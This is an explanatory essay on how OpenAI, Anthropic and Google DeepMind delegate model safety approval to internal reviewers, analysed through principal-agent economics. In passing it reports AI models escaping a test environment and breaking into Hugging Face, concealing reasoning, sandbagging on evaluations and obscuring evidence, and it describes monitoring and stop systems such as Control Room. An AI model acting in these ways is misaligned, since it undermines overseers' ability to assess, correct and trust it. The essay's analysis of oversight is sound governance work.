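# Delegating AI safety approval to internal teams: private knowledge, incentives and review

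## Who approves an AI model and why the overseer depends on them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to keep training, use internally or release. The chief executive and the board of directors are responsible for that decision. They did not run the tests, and most of them could not judge the raw results, so they rely on an internal team that can. That team knows more than they do, and its goals may differ slightly from theirs.

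Economists call this a principal-agent relationship. The principal, or overseer, is whoever is accountable for the decision. The agent, or reviewer, is the person or team that assesses the risk and then recommends or makes the decision. A sign-off is a recorded approval that lets the model move to its next stage.

### The chain of approval

Approval starts with evaluators, who send the model harmful requests to see whether it complies, set it difficult tasks to find out what it can do, and try to get round its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of this testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. A safety lead or a committee of senior staff turns the results into a recommendation, which the chief executive accepts or rejects under the board's supervision.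 For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

Everyone in the middle of the chain is both an overseer and a reviewer. The safety lead oversees the evaluators and reviews for the chief executive, and the board learns much of what it knows from the chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

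OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages at which approval comes up: research, when the company trains and tests the model in sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, or release. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. During training, nobody yet knows how far to trust the model's behaviour, so the reviewer mostly asks whether the sealed-off environment will contain it. Once the model works on real systems, safety depends more on how it behaves.

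Training is the least settled of these checkpoints. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at its highest capability level. By September 2026, the company wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) continued, according to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

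On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced changes at all three points. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused general releases of new advanced models, delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, and set a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help research their successors.

### What the people below know

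In a hypothetical case, a company's rules require stronger safeguards once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. Two evaluators receive the model on Wednesday, and the launch meeting is on Friday. They run the standard tasks with the standard software. The model fails most of the tasks, and the evaluators send their superiors a report that reads "threshold not reached".

The evaluators' three-word conclusion is true, but the chief executive can't tell from it how thorough the testing was, because two months of work might have produced the same words. The evaluators had no time to give the model better tools or more attempts. They dropped one batch of runs because the software crashed, although the model had got surprisingly far in two of them. In another run, the model got through one barrier of the test environment and stopped at the next, which the evaluators mentioned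 to a colleague but did not write up. One of them suspects that another week would have changed the conclusion.

The length and vigour of testing matter because a failed task is weak evidence on its own. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, lists among the common elements an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's abilities. It is hard to tell from the result how well a team carried out that intention. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and the response from its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may well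 have been right, since automated tests can cover more in less time, but a reader cannot judge this from the number of days alone.

Doubts are even harder to pass upward. In November 2026 Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worried that their most advanced internal models might become too capable to release safely. Some of Axios's sources also described internal models that showed signs of concealing their reasoning. The sources were anonymous, so the account is weak evidence about the models, but it suggests that such worries circulate inside the companies. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a related complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that none of the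 outside assessors OpenAI admitted that month could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with employees were important because employees "tell you what you're missing".

### Hidden knowledge and hidden effort

The invented report contains two problems. The first is hidden knowledge, because the evaluators knew about the crashed runs and the broken barrier and the chief executive did not. The second is hidden effort, because the chief executive cannot see how hard the evaluators looked during the two days of testing. Here the evaluators may have nothing to conceal, because they never found out what the model could do.

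Fixing one of these problems can leave the other in place. If an overseer protects people who bring bad news, reviewers may report everything they know, but that may be very little if they tested lightly. Paying for long, aggressive testing may uncover a danger that the team then plays down. The two problems also reinforce each other. When bad news brings trouble, the easiest course for reviewers is not to look for it, since they then never have to lie about what they found.

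An overseer can sometimes learn what they need by asking, but they have to know what to ask and be able to check the answer. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the recipient can verify without effort, from "soft" information, which the recipient can treat only as a suggestion. A complete log of test runs is fairly hard information, at least for someone trained to read it. An evaluator's sense that the model was holding back is soft, and a chief executive can do little with it except decide how far to trust the evaluator.

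### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An overseer with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate is much better informed and their goals are not very different, because a poorly informed overseer who overrules the expert is likely to pick something worse. It is then sensible for the overseer to rubber-stamp the proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority without any formal right to it.

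Aghion and Tirole saw the same pattern at several levels of an organisation. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Overload makes this worse because an overseer with too many decisions cannot study each one. Urgency also makes it worse. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the finished documents before they get involved usually have no choice but to approve the annual report. A board that first hears of a model's risks in the week of the launch is in much the same position.

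Employees can also undermine an overseer's formal authority by threatening to leave, regardless of what they know about the models. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman and used it. Within days, by Fan and Nguyen's account, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back as chief executive by 22 November.

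A company can give its reviewers the formal power to advise the person who decides, to veto a model without being able to force its release, or to make the decision themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's guidance can range from approving a deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections, and the leadership makes the final decision. Reviewers' actual power can differ greatly from their formal power. If the leadership has always followed the group's advice, the group more or less decides. A safety lead who expects to lose the job after using a veto has little actual power to stop a model.

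### Who wants what

In the usual economic account, a boss has to restrain a subordinate who has a pet project. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate may favour a project because it brings private benefits, such as a better career or less work. In safety review the roles can be reversed, with the overseer keen to release the model and the reviewer holding back.

Money is one reason. Fan and Nguyen explain that investors in start-ups commonly insist on board seats, through which they can influence who runs the company. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A chief executive in that position has launch dates to meet and shareholders who watch them. The same month, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported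 a lawsuit in which the state of California alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court had ruled on the allegation.

Overseers sometimes choose delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's pause eleven days after the stock market debut, called the delays costly, and said that no specific incident had prompted them. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company's public statements include what the internal reviewers had recommended, so it is unclear whether the overseer was more cautious than the reviewers or followed their recommendations.

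Reviewers have mixed motives. They often hold shares too, which gives them a reason to favour release. Shared equity may bring reviewer and overseer closer together and help them trust each other, but it does nothing for people outside the company who would bear the harm. A reviewer's career may also depend on colleagues who have worked for months towards a launch. Reputation among other safety researchers gives reviewers a reason to be cautious, because it suffers badly if a model they cleared goes on to do damage.

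Reviewers are also blamed unevenly for their mistakes. A reviewer who misses a danger may be named in a public investigation. A needless delay rarely comes to light, because the company releases the model later, nothing goes wrong, and everyone can credit the extra care. A reviewer who thinks mainly about blame from outside will therefore ask for too much testing and stop too many models. Inside the company, the blame may fall more heavily on delay, since the people whose launch has slipped know who held it up. Excess caution also does harm. Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, wrote that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first, and needless delay is a loss on either ground.

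Nobody can say in advance which way a reviewer's preferences will differ from the overseer's, or whose will be closer to the public's. If the overseer is in a hurry, a reviewer who faithfully carries out the overseer's wishes does not act as a safeguard.

### Why companies delegate anyway

A chief executive could in principle study each model personally, but judging whether a test drew out a model's full ability takes specialist knowledge. Frequent updates add to the difficulty. OpenAI notes in its account of the updated framework that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and every improvement may raise the safety question again. Companies also limit who may see unreleased models, training data and the details of safeguards, because these are valuable to competitors and thieves. The people who already have access are therefore the natural reviewers.

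Aghion and Tirole add a reason to delegate that is unrelated to convenience, which is that delegation gives the subordinate more reason to investigate. A subordinate who knows that the boss may overrule the conclusion has less reason to work hard to reach one. However, the boss loses control by delegating, because the subordinate will sometimes choose what the boss would not have chosen.

### Internal deployment

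Outsiders depend on the same reviewers, though less directly, and they depend on them most when a model is used only inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company and are also on sale. A wider definition, which covers any use by the company's own staff and systems whether or not the model is released, fits the approval problem better because the risk comes from what the model can reach.

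Outside customers use a chatbot through a controlled interface, but Stix and colleagues describe internal systems that might have permission to read the company's code, run experiments on its computers and write software for training the next model. These systems might also run with fewer safeguards. Researchers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request, and safeguards can make a model less useful, which creates some pressure to loosen them. A company's usual commercial reason for care, its reputation with customers, is weaker when a model has no customers. Staff may then discover a dangerous ability by running into it at work.

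OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expect such periods to get longer, possibly lasting a system's whole working life, because a company whose models speed up its own research benefits from keeping the best ones from competitors.

Much of this was conjecture in 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge how little public evidence they had. Later evidence is mixed. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers cited in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". But OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Outsiders can do little to check either statement independently.

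Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that releasing a model produces information the company does not control, as users complain, researchers probe the product and journalists write about it. When a model is used only internally, information comes out only if the company decides to share it. Laws in California and New York do cover internal use, but they require only confidential summaries of the risk, not the underlying evaluation data. A regulator who reads such a summary knows roughly as much as the chief executive who was told "threshold not reached", but has no staff at the company to ask for more.

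Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies. An Internal Deployment Team would do the technical monitoring, and an Internal Deployment Oversight Board would make the final decisions on who may use a model and for what. The board could sit outside the company, or even within a government agency, but it would still depend on the team for regular updates on the model's abilities. The proposal reduces this dependence by letting the board review usage, audit permissions and call in outside assessors.

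An outsider with real access can find flaws that even the insiders do not know about. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and, as Charnock and colleagues report, discovered several new vulnerabilities. Even fully candid reviewers at Anthropic could not have reported these flaws to their chief executive before someone found them.

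## What the companies' written rules say about who decides

AI companies publish rules on who may approve a model. These rules are fair evidence of formal authority, because a company that ignored them would be breaking a public commitment. They are much weaker evidence of real authority, because the same rules could apply whether the chief executive challenges every report or has never rejected the committee's recommendation.

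A reader can still learn from the rules who writes the risk assessment, who makes a recommendation, who decides and who can undo the decision. Who appoints the reviewers also matters, because a reviewer who owes the job to someone keen to launch has a reason to agree with that person, even if the procedure looks good.

### OpenAI's advisory group

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a new biological weapon.

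Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies or outside evaluators, before it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains with the safeguards in place (the residual risk). The group bases its recommendation on the two reports.

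OpenAI expects staff to include in the Capabilities Report any noteworthy observations that affect how to read the results, and in the Safeguards Report any notable limitations. The two evaluators in the hypothetical case should therefore have written up the crashed runs and the broken barrier. But they would have had to recognise these as noteworthy, and if they had left them out, the group would have had no easy way to tell.

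Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and accepts any residual risk. The leadership can also decide at any time without the group's participation, because the group has no ability to "filibuster", that is, to block a decision by delaying it. One sensible reason for this rule is that a committee able to stop a launch by failing to meet would have an unintended veto. Another is that somebody has to act in an emergency. But OpenAI did not limit the rule to emergencies, for which the framework has a separate fast-track procedure.

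The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says it wants to keep some experience in the group while bringing in fresh perspectives. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. Under these terms, the leadership can easily remove a member it finds difficult by letting the year run out. To outsiders, and perhaps to the other members, this would look like ordinary rotation.

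The group has more power at the beginning of the process than at the end. It approves the threat models, the company's descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm. It also has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. These early judgements matter because a model that nobody thinks dangerous may never get a full review. A case from the summer of 2026 shows how such judgements can go wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. It is unclear who made that estimate or whether the advisory group saw it.

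The board sits above the leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from the leadership. The board may, where necessary, reverse a decision or order a different course. But it has to notice that something is wrong before it can use these powers, and Appendix B makes the leadership its source of information. A release also doesn't have to wait until the committee has looked at it. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, an online comparison of company policies, describes the advisory group as reporting to both the leadership and the committee, but under Appendix B the group's recommendations go to the leadership.

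### What changed from the 2023 version

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, gave a larger role to a named team, Preparedness. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the team was to examine what the models could do and write reports for the advisory group and the leadership. The board could veto the resulting decisions.

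That version also set fixed limits based on each model's risk score, which took its safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate limits for release and further training.

In 2025 OpenAI replaced the limit on release with a judgement. It may now release a model with High capability if its leadership decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had a technical reason for the change, having come to regard its old method of repeating the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on as flawed. A determined attacker may still get answers from a model that refused every request in a test, so it makes sense to examine each safeguard separately. But a chief executive who wants to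 release a model can more easily argue about whether a risk is small enough than about whether a score is above "medium". This difference is limited, because people inside the company assigned the scores too.

The board's formal power may have grown, because a veto can only stop a decision, whereas under the 2025 version the board can also order something else. Between the two versions, OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee with the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. Under Appendix B, the committee reviews decisions and the board can reverse them. The appendix does not mention the power to delay, so it is unclear whether the committee could hold up a release on its own.

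### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW published the denial, and TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

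The two sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. They also agree that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, has moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. They disagree about whether a group of people who have those duties and share a boss is still a team.

As TNW points out, there is a case for the new arrangement. A central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and reviewers who sit beside the engineers may learn things that a separate team would miss. But these reviewers also depend more on the goodwill of colleagues who want to launch. Someone also has to combine the biology reviewer's concerns about a model with the cyber reviewer's, and under the new arrangement that is presumably Jain.

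Neither account implies a breach of the written procedure. Appendix B gives duties to the advisory group, its chair, the leadership, the head of the safety organisation and the board, but none to the Preparedness team. OpenAI could therefore reorganise the people who produce most of the evidence without changing its rules about who decides.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

On the day it issued the denial, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. According to Constantin, the company explained that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for models at the Critical level. It had said that it would halt further development of such models until it had done so, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

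A model reached that level on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework, and it is unclear whether the rewritten version has appeared since. *Path to Astra* includes a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI seems to have settled the standard for this level at about the same time as it judged a model against it. Its rules allow this because the advisory group recommends and the leadership decides on changes to the framework, just as they do for releases.

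The safety cases that OpenAI proposed the same month extend approval to training itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure the proposal would be enough but thought that, if fully carried out, it would be far ahead of current practice. By November the company had adopted part of it. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, any research task in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions and not just answering questions, must now have an approved safety case.

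The accounts by thezvi and The Insider do not identify who gives the approval. A large laboratory runs a great many experiments, so if each one needs a sign-off, people far below the chief executive must be giving most of them. That would be full delegation, in which the reviewer decides, although the best-known committee in the company's framework can only advise.

Control Room, the system that enforces these approvals, gives each research task an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room and does not continue if someone has stopped the task. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. A second AI model monitors the training of every frontier model and can trigger a stop when it detects a problem. If Control Room fails, frontier research halts until the system is working again. By contrast, if the advisory group does not respond,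 the leadership can go ahead.

Under the staged reviews that OpenAI described in November, the company may review its determinations with the advisory group, and the SSC oversees them. This wording doesn't require the company to consult the group. If the group sees only the cases that someone chooses to bring to it, whoever chooses them holds much of the group's power.

A missing review could do the most damage when a model moves into internal use. Employees can then give it access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 2025 framework covers agents for internal use only if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. For a model with High cyber capability, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. Someone still has to decide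 which advances are substantial and which deployments are large-scale.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, approval centres on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

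At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans based on it can go ahead. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body that appoints Anthropic directors.

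Sending the comments along with the report is useful because a director at Anthropic should be able to read an employee's objection in the employee's own words, whereas a director at OpenAI may get only the leadership's account of it. This helps with hidden knowledge, at least when someone has written it down. It helps less with hidden effort, since colleagues who comment on a thin set of tests may not know how little time the testers had. The directors also receive the comments after the decision, so they would have to reverse it rather than just withhold their agreement.

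If the chief executive and the RSO must both agree, each has a veto. But Anthropic does not specify what happens when they disagree, or who appoints the RSO and can dismiss them, so it is unclear how safely the RSO could use theirs.

The RSO's other duties include proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, making sure it has enough resources and dealing with reports that somebody has broken it. An RSO who interpreted a rule too generously might therefore also handle the complaint about it. As a partial safeguard, staff can report to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's own conduct must reach at least one director. The board hears every quarter about reports of possible breaches, including those that turned out to be unfounded. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions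 were good.

### When rivals' models are part of the argument

Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. The argument can be sound, but it is also convenient for companies in a race, since each can point to the others' models. It therefore makes sense to require approval from people who do not run the business.

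The requirement depends on somebody judging that the argument plays a major role, and Anthropic does not specify who makes that judgment. Staff who draft a report could avoid the extra approval by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms and mentioning competitors only in passing. Directors who read the whole report might notice this, but only after the chief executive and the RSO had approved it.

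OpenAI has a similar exception, but it gives the board no special role. If a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than requiring only a signature, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met them.

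### Who else gets to read the evidence

Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had promised the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

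Two hundred readers are a fairly strong check on what goes into a report, because some of them will have run the tests and can see whether an inconvenient result is missing. But they have no vote on the decision, and the check works only if those who notice a problem are willing to speak up.

In April 2026 the LTBT gained the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also arrange such a review if a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each declare that important information is missing, so none of them can block that finding alone. The outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually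 to have the full outside review finished before the board and the LTBT do their own reviews, though even then the chief executive and the RSO would already have decided.

Anthropic can also start using a risky model internally between two Risk Reports, but the next report must explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so a team that is slow to make it also delays the deadline.

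Anthropic's rules are harder to change than OpenAI's, at least formally. Anthropic's chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic still issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The April change strengthened the LTBT, and the July change reduced the number of employees entitled to the complete report.

### When AI systems produce the evidence

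All these procedures depend on the people at the bottom of the chain knowing what happened in the tests. Anthropic expects this to become less certain. It warns that once AI can automate AI research, AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment, and might also be good at deception and obscuring evidence. Anyone assessing the risk should then consider the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect".

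An evaluator would then be in the chief executive's position, having to decide how far to believe a summary from a system that had seen more than they had. Asking for a complete log is less useful if the system under suspicion helped write the log or chose what it included.

Anthropic puts this warning among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plan for the same stage is to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. People could not read that many logs, so some use of AI is probably unavoidable. But a model with a hidden flaw might then check the records of other models with the same flaw.

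OpenAI has a related concern about "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. It proposes finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. With the second option, the reviewer does not need to know whether the model was holding back. But it will also stop some harmless models, and a reviewer who insists on it will have to defend a delay without a dangerous result to point to.

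### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses committees, whereas Anthropic uses two named officers. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the part of Google DeepMind's 2025 framework that applies when a model reaches an "alert threshold", an early warning that the model may be approaching a dangerous capability. The company then draws up a response plan and submits it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for approval. Its examples of these bodies are its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

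Committee approval is stronger than advice, because a plan that needs approval cannot go ahead without it. But the three councils are only examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell which will decide in a given case. If staff can choose among them, they may prefer the one most likely to agree. A committee is also harder to hold to account than a person, since each member can say afterwards that the others were satisfied.

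### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is one of two sets of public rules that now apply to these arrangements. It lets large developers choose their own decision-makers but requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a description of the internal governance practices they use to implement it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about who does what. Signatories must define who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. They must divide these duties among the board, the executives and the operational teams. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to let its safety reviewers block a release.

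OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the California law and the European Code. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the law and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes, responsible for complying with the Code. For more detail on who approves a deployment, it refers the reader back to Appendix B, which gives the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. When OpenAI published the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

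The legal document covers a wider range of harms than the Preparedness Framework. It includes incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the framework's death threshold is in the thousands. The Irish directors have a duty of oversight, but the document does not specify whether they could stop a release approved by the leadership in California. They also face the same difficulty as any other board, and are further from the people who ran the tests.

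OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to this document. Safety staff and executives may propose changes, but the legal department determines which are necessary. Important changes go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the reasons for them within 30 days. Lawyers are a natural choice for a document about compliance, but their first concern is likely to be whether the company meets its obligations, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe.

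### Weak boards and insulated boards

The usual worry about these arrangements is that boards are too weak. Directors hear about most decisions after the executives have made them, and largely from the executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days, which is another reason to doubt that boards have enough power.

Fried and Reiter, who write on corporate governance, have the opposite worry, about directors who are insulated from investors. In an ordinary company, shareholders who think the directors are doing badly can vote them out. If a trust or a non-profit body chooses the directors instead, investors lose some or all of that power. This insulation is meant to let directors put safety before profit, but it protects careless or mistaken directors just as well. Investors are not a reliable check on safety, since they may well want an earlier launch. But they have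 a strong reason to notice incompetence, and it is not obvious who would watch for it in their place.

A board can have both problems, since one is about what directors know and when they learn it, and the other is about who can remove them. Investors might be unable to remove a board that still depends entirely on the chief executive for its information. That board would be poorly placed to correct the executives' mistakes, and nobody would be well placed to correct the board's own. More independence would not help it much, and it would gain more from hearing directly from the reviewers before the launch.

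The table compares the formal arrangements in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's policy of July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the assessment | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Internal experts, in a Risk Report |
| Who advises | The SAG | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, who comment on the draft |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO |
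| When the board comes in | The SSC can review decisions, and the board may reverse them | The board and the LTBT receive the decision afterwards, but must approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who appoints the reviewers | The leadership appoints the SAG and its chair, for one-year terms | Unspecified for the RSO; the LTBT approves the choice of outside reviewers |
| What employees can read | A summary on request, within limits | The complete report for at least 200 staff, and a minimally redacted one for all staff with regular clearance |
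| Who changes the rules | The leadership, on the SAG's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the RSO, after consulting the LTBT |

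## Models of when to hand over the decision

At OpenAI the reviewers advise, while at Anthropic one of them signs alongside the chief executive. Economists have studied the choice between such arrangements for more than forty years, mostly with division managers, loan officers and public officials in mind. In their models, the best choice depends on how much more the reviewer knows than the overseer and how much their goals differ. The models are too simple to predict what a particular safety team will do, but they can show which arrangements work badly even when everyone behaves sensibly.

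### A ship-or-hold example

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 1 to the company and that an accident would cost 50. The probability of an accident, p, lies between 0 and 10%, with every value equally likely. The reviewer learns p from the tests, while the overseer knows only the range.

Shipping brings an average gain of 1 − 50p, so the overseer would want to ship whenever p is below 2%. The reviewer may instead put the harm of an accident at h, and would then ship whenever p is below 1/h. With h = 20, the reviewer would ship at any risk below 5%, and with h = 100, only at risks below 1%.

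An overseer who could see p would ship one model in five and gain 0.1 on average across all models. The loss from any other arrangement is how far its average result falls short of 0.1. An overseer who never ships gains nothing, so the loss is 0.1. One who always ships runs an average risk of 5%, so the average result is −1.5 and the loss is 1.6.

Let the reviewer's threshold be t = 1/h. The reviewer and the overseer disagree only about models whose risk lies between t and 2%, which are a share 10 × |t − 0.02| of all models. The loss from a wrong decision rises from zero at 2% to 50 × |t − 0.02| at the reviewer's threshold, so it averages 25 × |t − 0.02|. Multiplying the share by the average loss gives an expected loss under delegation of 250 × (t − 0.02)².

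| Who decides | Ships when p is below | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ships anything | – | 0.1 |
| Reviewer with h = 20 | 5% | 0.225 |
| Reviewer with h = 25 | 4% | 0.1 |
| Reviewer with h = 35 | 2.9% | 0.018 |
| Reviewer with h = 50 | 2% | 0 |
| Reviewer with h = 100 | 1% | 0.025 |
| Everything ships | – | 1.6 |

Delegating to the reviewer with h = 35 gives the overseer about four-fifths of the benefit of perfect knowledge, even though this reviewer takes accidents noticeably less seriously than the overseer does. Delegating to the reviewer with h = 25 is no better than banning all releases, and delegating to the one with h = 20 is worse than a ban.

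### Advice on a yes-or-no decision

The overseer could instead keep the decision and ask the reviewer for a recommendation. In *Accept or Reject*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) analyse decisions of this kind, such as whether a bank should approve a mortgage when the loan officer who proposes it is rewarded for each completed loan. They find that if the overseer has no information of their own, advice leads to the same decisions as delegation, provided the reviewer's bias is small enough for the overseer to follow the advice. If the bias is larger, advice is better because the overseer can ignore it.

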